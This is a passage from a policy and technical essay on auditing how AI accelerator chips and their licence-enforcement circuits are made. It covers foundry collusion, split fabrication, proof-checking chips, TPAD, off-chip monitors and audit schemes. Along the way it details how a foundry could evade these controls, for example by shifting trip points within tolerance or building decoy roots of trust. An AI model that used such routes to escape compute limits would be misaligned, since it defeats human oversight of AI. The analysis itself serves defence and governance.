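| Two chips, both must approve | Can only block it | Can free it or block it |
| Three chips, any two must approve | Can do neither | Can free it or block it |

In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues warn that comparing two foundries' chips gives no assurance if the foundries collude. They thought collusion was a real possibility because so few companies could make advanced chips. They counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries and expected only four to reach 14 nm. A licence checker doesn't need a top-end process, so its designer has more foundries to choose from.

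Collusion can cancel most of the benefit of using two foundries, even when it is unlikely. If each foundry independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. If dishonesty at one raises the chance at the other to 30 per cent, perhaps because the same government influences both, the chance that both are dishonest rises to 3 in 1,000. Foundries in rival countries are therefore the better choice. A Chinese foundry might help to free Chinese chips from a limit, but an American one would have little reason to help. Each could still block the other side's machines under the two-chip rule, which is a reason to pay for a third chip.

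Using different foundries doesn't protect against a dishonest designer, since both would build the same back door. The method also works better for exact answers than for sensor readings, which never agree perfectly, so any comparison of readings needs a tolerance, and a small shift within it could go undetected. Finally, the foundry that makes the AI accelerator could build it to ignore a refusal from the checking chips, so those chips have to control something the accelerator needs, such as its power supply.

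### Splitting one chip between two foundries

In split fabrication, one foundry makes the transistors and lower layers, and a second, trusted foundry adds the upper wiring. The first foundry then lacks some of the connections that would show which gates check the licence. The protection depends on how much the first foundry can work out from the part of the design it receives.

A working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, an American trade body, concluded in *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) that split fabrication would not be practical in the near future, though it allowed that this might change. The second foundry has to line up its masks with layers from another factory, and its materials have to stick to those layers and withstand the same heat. Each pair of foundries effectively creates a new manufacturing process, which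 somebody has to develop and qualify, and the companies would have to share some of their most sensitive secrets. To give a sense of the cost, the group cites an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing design blocks for TSMC's processes.

Split fabrication would also do little to protect a trip point, because a foundry can shift every transistor on the wafer without knowing what any of them is for.

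NDIA was more hopeful about splitting a design between separate chips and sending only the sensitive one to a trusted foundry. This adds development cost, can reduce performance and exposes the connections between the chips. An enforcement circuit suits this approach because it is small, but its link to the accelerator would need protection.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Wahby, Howald and their co-authors proposed a way to use a fast chip from an untrusted foundry without trusting its output. The fast chip does a computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. A slower chip from a trusted foundry, probably made on an older process, checks the proof.

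The designer first writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. When the fast chip returns its answer, the trusted chip asks it random questions. The replies reduce a claim about one layer's results to a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the start. The final claim concerns only the inputs, which the trusted chip already has and can check itself. The chance that it accepts a wrong answer is less than

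(⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5*d* × log₂ *G*) ÷ *p*,

where *n* is the number of outputs, *d* the number of layers, *G* the number of operations in each layer and *p* the large prime number on which the arithmetic is based. With 1,024 outputs, 20 layers, 1,024 operations per layer and a prime of about 2⁶¹, that is 1,010 ÷ 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or roughly 1 in 2,300 trillion.

This limit holds whatever the foundry did to the fast chip. A Trojan that stayed dormant through factory testing will still make the proof fail as soon as it changes a result. This guarantee is stronger than any provided by the tests and images described so far.

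The fast chip has to do extra work to prove its results. In earlier proof systems, proving a computation took at least 100,000 times as much work as doing it. Wahby and colleagues thought that a newer manufacturing process could make up for this, because old processes are so inefficient. They rate India's 800 nm process as 100 million times worse than the best of the time, measured by area multiplied by energy. Their design, Zebra, beat a trusted chip working alone only if the two chips' processes were more than a decade apart and the computation could be written naturally as tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. It was then about two to three times better on some tasks. Zebra also relied on trusted calculations done in advance, which the operator would receive on a hard drive.

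*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calls the hard-drive assumption "preposterous" and includes the cost of the preparation. Its new design broke even on running costs at about 30 identical computations in parallel, though the paper still describes the absolute cost as very high.

The method fits enforcement circuits poorly. A licence check is small enough for a trusted chip to do itself. Proving an entire training run would be more valuable, but AI models use rounded numbers and comparisons, which these proofs handle inefficiently. A proof also shows only that the answer is correct, which it can be even when the chip is computing a forbidden model.

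### Check bits that the foundry can't predict

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) puts the checking on the same chip and hides part of it from the foundry. It adds a circuit that predicts a few check bits for each result. Each check bit records whether a selection of the output bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A second circuit calculates the check bits from the actual result and raises an alarm if they differ from the predicted ones.

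Engineers have long used such codes to catch accidental errors, but a saboteur who knows the selection can change two bits at once and leave the check bit correct. TPAD therefore uses random selections and adds programmable switches, which the buyer sets after manufacture so that the foundry sees the switches but not their settings. In a test on a small open-source processor, the researchers put 64 to 80 switches on the path to each protected output, which allows at least 2⁶⁴ settings. The alarm signal also changes constantly in a pattern that only the buyer programs, so a foundry can't lock it at "no error". A separate monitor, which could come from an older trusted factory, checks the pattern.

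A random wrong result has a 1 in 2ʳ chance of matching *r* unknown check bits. Three bits therefore catch 87.5 per cent of wrong results and eight catch 99.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues report the same range of detection rates for the processor when the Trojan's maker lacks detailed knowledge of the design. The protection added 114 to 165 per cent to the processor's area and 34 to 61 per cent to its power use, with almost no loss of speed. On specialised circuits, it could add as little as 7.4 per cent to the area while detecting 99.998 per cent of such Trojans. The results come from simulations and from test chips that could imitate Trojans.

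More than doubling the area of an AI accelerator would be impractical, but protecting only the enforcement circuit could be practical. Petrie's blocks take up about half a per cent of an H100, so even TPAD's highest overhead would add less than 1 per cent to the chip's area. Unlike factory tests, TPAD would then detect a licence check that gave a wrong answer after years of working correctly.

TPAD would not detect a shifted sensor, because "no alarm" is a legitimate output and the logic passes it on correctly. It also doesn't target Trojans that leak secrets without changing any output. It assumes the original design is honest and the system runs in a trusted environment. An AI company that wants to escape its limit is not a trusted operator, so the monitor would have to report to somebody else.

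### Checking from outside the chip

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider moving the checks off the AI chip entirely. When one chip both runs and verifies the work, its designer has to trade speed against security, and a flaw in the silicon may be impossible to fix. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

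Separate devices could monitor the chips instead. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips or servers, and sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. Trusted computers would compare these records with the work the owner declared. The AI chip's foundry would have no part in making any of this equipment.

The devices could share one simple, published design. Rival states could oversee their manufacture, scan them and take a random sample apart. A power sensor doesn't need the newest transistors, so it could be made with an older process, like the trusted checkers in Zebra and TPAD. That would make inspection realistic, because the examiners in the 2023 imaging test found every altered cell on the three older generations of chip.

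The main objection is that an outside device has to infer what the chip is doing. Power use gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations, and a tap can't read encrypted traffic without the key. The most revealing taps would sit between individual AI chips, but the links there carry about a terabyte a second and are often proprietary or sealed into the same package, so installing taps would mean redesigning the hardware. Taps between servers are easier to fit but capture less information. Even there, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive about every ten seconds, so the device has to take samples.

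The device also has to stay attached to the right wires, and an owner could try to route data around it. Protecting it requires tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and random inspections, perhaps for millions of devices.

Baker and colleagues accept these difficulties but reply that when a rule concerns thousands of chips running for months, it matters little if a small fraction of the work escapes notice. They also propose that trusted computers repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work, so that a false declaration would have to match both the repeated results and the outside measurements. They expect outside checks to suit the early years of an agreement best, because dangerous systems may later need less computation, which would make small errors matter more.

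A power sensor outside the chip is a good answer to factory tampering in particular. A sabotaged meter inside the chip could report almost no work while the chip ran at full speed, but an outside sensor would detect the discrepancy even with an error of 10 per cent. The sensor can only report the breach, however, so somebody has to act on the report.

A separate device can be small and still be insecure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification.

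### Open-source roots of trust

Both on-chip and off-chip checks usually depend on a root of trust, a small circuit that holds the keys and verifies the rest of the system. OpenTitan, for example, is a root of trust with a public design. The draft *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) proposes, as a research goal, combining open designs with microscope images of the finished chips so that users would not have to trust the manufacturer. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor.)

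If the design is open, outsiders can look for back doors in it. One expert told Baker's team that a hardware security laboratory does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems, which are easier to study. But outsiders can't tell from the design whether the foundry followed it, so somebody still has to image the chips or supervise the factory.

A root of trust may protect nothing even if it is a perfect copy of an open design. Baker and colleagues point out that it could be a decoy. A manufacturer could build it faithfully but wire the accelerator to run with or without its authorization. To rule this out, an examiner has to trace the connections into the rest of the chip, which requires the accelerator's layout, and the accelerator's designer normally keeps that secret.

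## What would an independent audit examine, and who could run it?

In an independent audit, a body that neither makes nor owns the chips examines designs, factories, records and sampled chips. Even a perfect open design needs this check, because the chips could still be altered during manufacturing. An audit can also look for causes, which a test on a finished chip cannot do. For example, an engineer who deliberately shifts a trip point may leave an altered setting, a time and a user name in the factory's records.

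### The proposals so far

The broadest proposal is *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, April 2026), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. It sets out a threat model covering design through manufacturing and highlights the attacks with the greatest impact. It also evaluates existing countermeasures and concludes that no single technique protects a chip well enough. The experiments described so far support this conclusion, since every method misses at least one kind of tampering.

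Ilhan's team would therefore combine several defences and apply the strictest checks to the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage. An AI processor would get more attention than the controller in a washing machine. This is sensible because nobody could examine every kind of chip in depth, but the level of checking has to be set for the whole production run, since a weak sensor that hardly matters in one AI processor does matter in 100,000 of them. Saboteurs can also learn which parts get less scrutiny. If auditors study the AI processor and ignore the power controller beside it, the power controller becomes the better target.

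The Oxford proposal would have neutral third-party authorities run the audits, in the hope that even geopolitical rivals could accept the results. Because the industry is secretive, the auditors would use methods for sharing data without revealing trade secrets.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give a more detailed plan for the factory in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the FlexHEG series. They want an international body, the main member states, or both to oversee the production of guarantee processors. Each major bloc would keep a representative on site. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, so that making anything else would need the body's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each processor at a randomly chosen site. About one finished device in 1,000 would get much harsher tests, including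 setting off its self-disablement mechanism, and a laboratory would image some of these devices in detail. They calculate that sampling at this rate gives a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000.

Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices to customers at random, so that no buyer could be sure of getting a compromised batch. This works well against a saboteur who alters only a few chips and needs to obtain them. It helps less if a country makes chips only for its own companies, because the altered chips will reach a friendly owner anyway.

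The proposed registry would cover FlexHEG devices, other AI chips, data centres, factories and chip-making machines, all subject to random inspection. Factory inspections would look for production lines that make unregistered AI chips. They would not detect a registered chip with a weakened sensor, so finding one depends on oversight of production.

Other proposals cover the subject more briefly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors review chip designs for back doors and check that a few randomly selected chips match the design. It rates physical inspection of factories as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. That seems right for counting chips and checking which products a line makes, but learning to detect a deliberate shift in someone else's manufacturing process would surely take longer. *Technical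 Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists factory inspections, limits on the number of chips, and checks that new chips contain their governance mechanisms as specified. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of relying on features built into AI chips, and propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate sources of evidence.

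All of this exists only on paper, because there is no production of enforcement circuits to audit yet.

### An audit from start to finish

The following sequence combines these proposals with checks that some chip buyers already use.

1. Design records. The auditors receive the circuit's description and the layout file before production starts. They confirm with their own software that the two match, review the logic and keep a fingerprint of the file. This can expose a back door that the designer put in. Comparing a finished chip with its layout would miss it, because the layout contains the back door too. Reviewers can overlook a subtle weakness, so Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify every choice. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.
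2. Mask records. The auditors simulate what the foundry's corrected shapes will print and compare the result with the approved layout. They also record each mask's identity and check it against the logs of the exposure machines. A foundry could use honest masks for most wafers and an altered set for a few lots. Tests on chips from the honest lots would find nothing, but the logs or a count of the masks could reveal the extra set.
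3. Process recipes and their change logs. A recipe is the list of temperatures, times and gas flows that a machine follows. The auditors look at every change since they approved the recipe, who asked for it and why. This is the best chance of exposing a shift within tolerance, which no single chip can reveal. A logged change also gives a tester the date needed to compare lots from before and after it. If the foundry biased the recipe before anyone approved it, the log will show no change.
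4. The history of each lot. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, reports the findings of 27 experts whom the US Air Force's chief scientist assembled. They suggest looking for unexpected delays, which might have given somebody an opportunity to tamper with a lot, and for lots that the factory treated differently. This could expose tampering with one lot when the chip testers happened to sample others.
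5. Wafer and scrap counts. Suppose a foundry starts 1,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each, and 20 wafers break. That leaves 58,800 chips. If 41,000 pass and auditors watch the destruction of 17,500 rejects, 300 are missing. Somebody may have sold them without registration or without their safety limit. No chip test could discover this, because the missing chips never reach the tester.
6. Staff access and test programs. The auditors check who could edit recipes, handle masks or change the pass limits, and they interview staff privately. One person who both altered a recipe and widened the matching tolerance would deserve questions. The chip itself would show a pass, since the tester would have used the wider limit.
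7. Sampled chips. The auditors collect chips that the factory couldn't predict they would choose, measure the trip points with their own instruments and send some chips for imaging. This checks the silicon against the records. An honest-looking recipe log and a wrong average trip point can't both be right, and neither would arouse suspicion if the foundry supplied both figures.

The random draw that selects chips for inspection has to satisfy parties who distrust each other. The factory first hands over a complete list of serial numbers. Each party then picks a secret number and gives the others a cryptographic hash of it. Once everyone has done this, they reveal their numbers and combine them to select chips from the list. If at least one party chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal, nobody could have steered the result.

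Most of the evidence in the other steps comes from the foundry, which can falsify it. If the foundry sends the auditors a fingerprint of each day's records, it can't rewrite them later, but it can still make a false entry on the day. So the auditors should compare the records with those of other companies, such as the firms that supply its wafers or service its machines.

### How existing schemes compare

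The Pentagon already runs something similar for its own chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits "trusted suppliers" for design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing, and its *Trusted Supplier Program* describes how the integrity of the people and processes involved is assessed. Coleman's panel found that trusted-foundry accreditation mainly protects secrets. It relies on good commercial practice to keep the chips free of tampering, without verifying that they are.

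It also covers only older technology. As of August 2023, the panel knew of no plan to accredit a process more advanced than 12 nm. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concludes that as long as foreign companies lead, the Pentagon cannot have a chip that is both "trusted" and the most advanced. An AI accelerator would have the same problem, but a small licence-checking chip made with an older accredited process would avoid it.

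In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official declared that the trusted-foundry model had failed, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). Its replacement, called quantifiable assurance, relies on design and manufacturing data instead of vetted staff. In a pilot, Intel and GlobalFoundries made three chips and provided the data specified in a draft standard. Nearly all of it already existed, because manufacturers record it for quality control. But suppliers delivered it in different formats, licences restricted who could see it, and the volume made analysis daunting. The pilot did uncover inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities that accreditation alone would not have revealed.

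Ilhan and colleagues want to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed". Coleman's panel objects to such language and says that people can evaluate assurance from evidence but can't quantify it. Both have a point. Auditors can plant known changes and measure how many they find, as the 2023 imaging team did, but they can't measure how likely a foundry is to cheat or how well they would detect a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

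The panel also disagrees with much of the concern about foundries. It rates mask and wafer fabrication as the least vulnerable steps for advanced chips, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter the process undetected. The panel would instead spend the money on design, packaging, testing and configuration. This is good advice against an outsider or a rogue employee, since foundries watch their own processes closely. It is much less useful if the foundry's management is the adversary, because the people watching the process would then work for the saboteur.

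The NSA's system for grading chips resembles the Oxford proposal. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) introduced it, and NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* explains that a chip's level depends on how critical the chip is to its system and on the national impact if that system fails or is subverted. On 25 August 2026, the agency released a catalogue of threats to custom chips in 18 categories and the first of three planned reports on how to meet each level (IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*). Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, welcomed the reports but pointed out that packages containing several chips are outside their main scope. AI accelerators usually fall outside that scope because they share a package with memory chips.

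Factory visits are routine for smartcard chips under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Evaluators typically check locks, access rights and the handling of masks and rejects at the sites where a chip is designed and made. These checks protect an honest manufacturer from thieves and intruders, but the evaluators don't treat the manufacturer as the likely attacker. Coleman's panel lists Common Criteria among the standards that could inform chip assurance, and says no standard for chip assurance itself exists yet.

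Traceability schemes record where each chip has been. *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the industry's trade association, SEMI, describes a "digital thread" from raw wafer to finished device, with cryptographic signatures that tie the design files and factory data to the silicon. A signature shows only that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, and a dishonest foundry can sign a false record, so the article goes too far in claiming that this prevents Trojan insertion. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* says several consortia have worked out how to combine physical identities with outside certificate authorities, but calls the implementation "spotty, at best".

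### What carries over from nuclear inspections

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches how nuclear verification practices might apply to chip factories. Owners would report their stocks of AI chips and chip-making machines. Inspectors would verify that a factory matches its declared design, look for tampering and undeclared items, place instruments on the production line and watch the exits continuously. The paper presents this as a hypothetical, not a policy recommendation.

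Most of these measures would catch missing chips, and they should work well. Chips are easy to count, and a leading factory is too large and too dependent on rare machines to hide easily. Inspectors have more trouble with undeclared sites. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting its declared nuclear material.

The nuclear analogy is weaker for altered chips. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure its radiation, and no operator can make it behave like another material. Counting and weighing chips would not reveal a sabotaged one, which may also pass its tests. The nuclear paper suggests inspecting the chip-making machines themselves to verify that they are set up to build the intended circuit. This idea is more relevant to a shifted trip point, but according to the paper it could be much harder and more disruptive,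 and would raise stronger fears about secrets.

### Who could run the audit?

A national agency has the staff and legal powers to run an audit, but other countries won't regard it as neutral. The NSA, for example, publishes some of the best public guidance on preventing chip tampering, but one of its leaked documents describes putting implants into other people's network equipment. The US and Chinese governments would be unlikely to accept certificates from each other's agencies.

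A commercial certifier is less political but has to find customers. If the chipmaker chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds problems may lose the contract. A levy on chips would avoid this, because it would fund the audits and let the regulator or treaty body assign the auditors. A charge of $30 on each $30,000 processor would raise $120 million from 4 million processors.

For a treaty between rivals, Aarne and Petrie's plan to have inspectors from each bloc present at the same time looks best. The inspectors don't have to be neutral, since each has a reason to notice what the others would prefer to overlook. Separate laboratories should examine the sampled chips, so that corrupting one laboratory isn't enough to hide tampering. This arrangement doesn't help if the blocs share an interest in weak limits, and Rekhi and colleagues are right to treat collusion as a separate threat.

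Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock requires about five employees. If three blocs each keep an inspector on duty at each of six facilities, permanent supervision requires about 90 inspectors, not counting the staff who analyse data or open chips.

### Secrets, money and honest auditors

Foundries guard their manufacturing recipes more closely than almost anything else, and an inspector from a rival country could be a spy. Design information is no easier to get. The Pentagon required the companies developing a GPS receiver chip to hand over all their design information, but licensing and confidentiality agreements kept some critical blocks out of the files, which limited reviewers' ability to rebuild and verify the chip.

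Some checks don't require a foundry to reveal secrets such as the temperatures in a recipe. For example, it can prove that a recipe file hasn't changed since its approval by showing that the file's fingerprint is the same. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the machine followed the recipe or that the approved version was free of tampering, so somebody has to read the recipe at least once, perhaps on a computer that never leaves the factory.

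Researchers are also trying to help outside laboratories analyse chip images without giving them confidential designs. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) uses a few real microscope pictures to generate artificial ones that look similar but heavily distort the circuit. Outside laboratories can use a program trained on these to recognise wires and other features, without receiving the original pictures. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) considers having laboratories train a shared program while each keeps its own pictures. Both approaches are useful for training, but a laboratory that images a real chip will still see its circuit and need the actual layout for comparison.

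There is no reliable estimate of the cost. Coleman's panel saw estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding protection of classified information to a commercial production line, and called them not credible without further analysis. Even $5 billion would be about 4 per cent of the $120 billion cost of replacing 4 million H100s. The pilot suggests that data collection could be fairly cheap, because foundries already have the data. A white paper on zero trust by NDIA, the American defence-industry association, warns that companies will need an economic reason to take part. A rule barring the sale of unaudited chips would give them one.

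More funding would not immediately solve the shortage of qualified auditors, because too few people have the skills. In April 2021 the NSA turned down a leading role in the Pentagon's new scheme because it couldn't expand quickly enough. *Limitations of auditability in production processes*, from CEZAMAT, a research centre at Warsaw University of Technology, says that finding a small hidden controller among billions of transistors takes so much time and such rare skills that it is largely impractical. It adds that a clean result is certain only for the chip examined, because others from the same batch may differ. Both points are fair if auditors search whole chips one by one, but they carry less weight if auditors concentrate on the circuit that enforces the limits and use mask and recipe records to connect the sampled chips with the rest.

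An audit can also certify good procedures at a factory that makes a bad product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for years while the company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. A chip foundry could similarly show auditors one set of recipes and use another in production. Unannounced visits make this harder, but the more important defence is to take products away and measure them. Trusted-foundry accreditation would be much stronger if it included independent measurements on randomly selected chips.

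### When do several checks add up?

Suppose one method catches 50 per cent of tampering and another catches 60 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, the stronger method misses 40 per cent of the half that escapes the weaker one, or 20 per cent of the total, so together they catch 80 per cent. But if the stronger method already catches everything the weaker one does, together they catch only 60 per cent, and the weaker method adds expense without improving detection.

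Overlap like this is likely when checks rely on the same physical effect. In a hypothetical case, half of all tampering changes the wiring and half shifts a trip point slightly. An imaging check catches 90 per cent of the wiring changes and 10 per cent of the shifts, while a trip-point check catches 10 per cent of the wiring changes and 90 per cent of the shifts. Each check catches 50 per cent overall, and within each kind of tampering, one check's misses are independent of the other's.

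| Checks used | Wiring changes caught | Shifts caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging alone | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Two imaging checks | 99% | 19% | 59% |
| Imaging and trip points | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives an expected detection rate of 75 per cent for either pair of checks, but the pairs actually catch 59 and 91 per cent of tampering. A saboteur who knows about the two imaging checks will choose a shift within manufacturing tolerance and escape detection 81 per cent of the time.

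Aarne and Petrie describe their production checks as "largely independent", which is reasonable if the attacker has to corrupt several machines unnoticed, rig the random allocation so that the altered batches reach a corrupt tester, and then avoid detection in the final sample. But a foundry that shifted every trip point within tolerance wouldn't need to rig anything, because honest testers would pass the chips too. Random allocation and a second tester would then add almost nothing. Examining the recipe and comparing trip points with a trusted average would still be useful, but both checks could fail together if the foundry supplied that average.

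Auditors can look for such overlaps by planting alterations and recording which checks catch which ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest regular authorised attacks on the production process, with rewards for success, and would let intelligence agencies take part. Auditors should report the results for each kind of tampering separately, since an overall detection rate would hide the weakness a saboteur will look for.

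### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no law or international agreement is publicly known to require an independent check on how AI chips in general are made. The nearest American rule covers military purchases. Section 224 of the defence act for 2020 required the Pentagon to set supply-chain security standards for chips by January 2021, and chips it buys from January 2023 onwards must meet them. The Inspector General found that the Pentagon missed the deadline for setting the standards. The Pentagon's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets its branches use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance or other approved methods that reflect the risk. It binds only the Pentagon, so it doesn't apply to companies that buy AI chips for commercial data centres.

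The Chip Security Act, which a US House committee approved in March 2026, concerns where chips are located. Its location checks would depend on correctly built hardware, but the act's main provisions don't call for an inspection of the factory that makes it. A processor with a sabotaged throttle would still meet the location requirement if it stayed in a permitted country.
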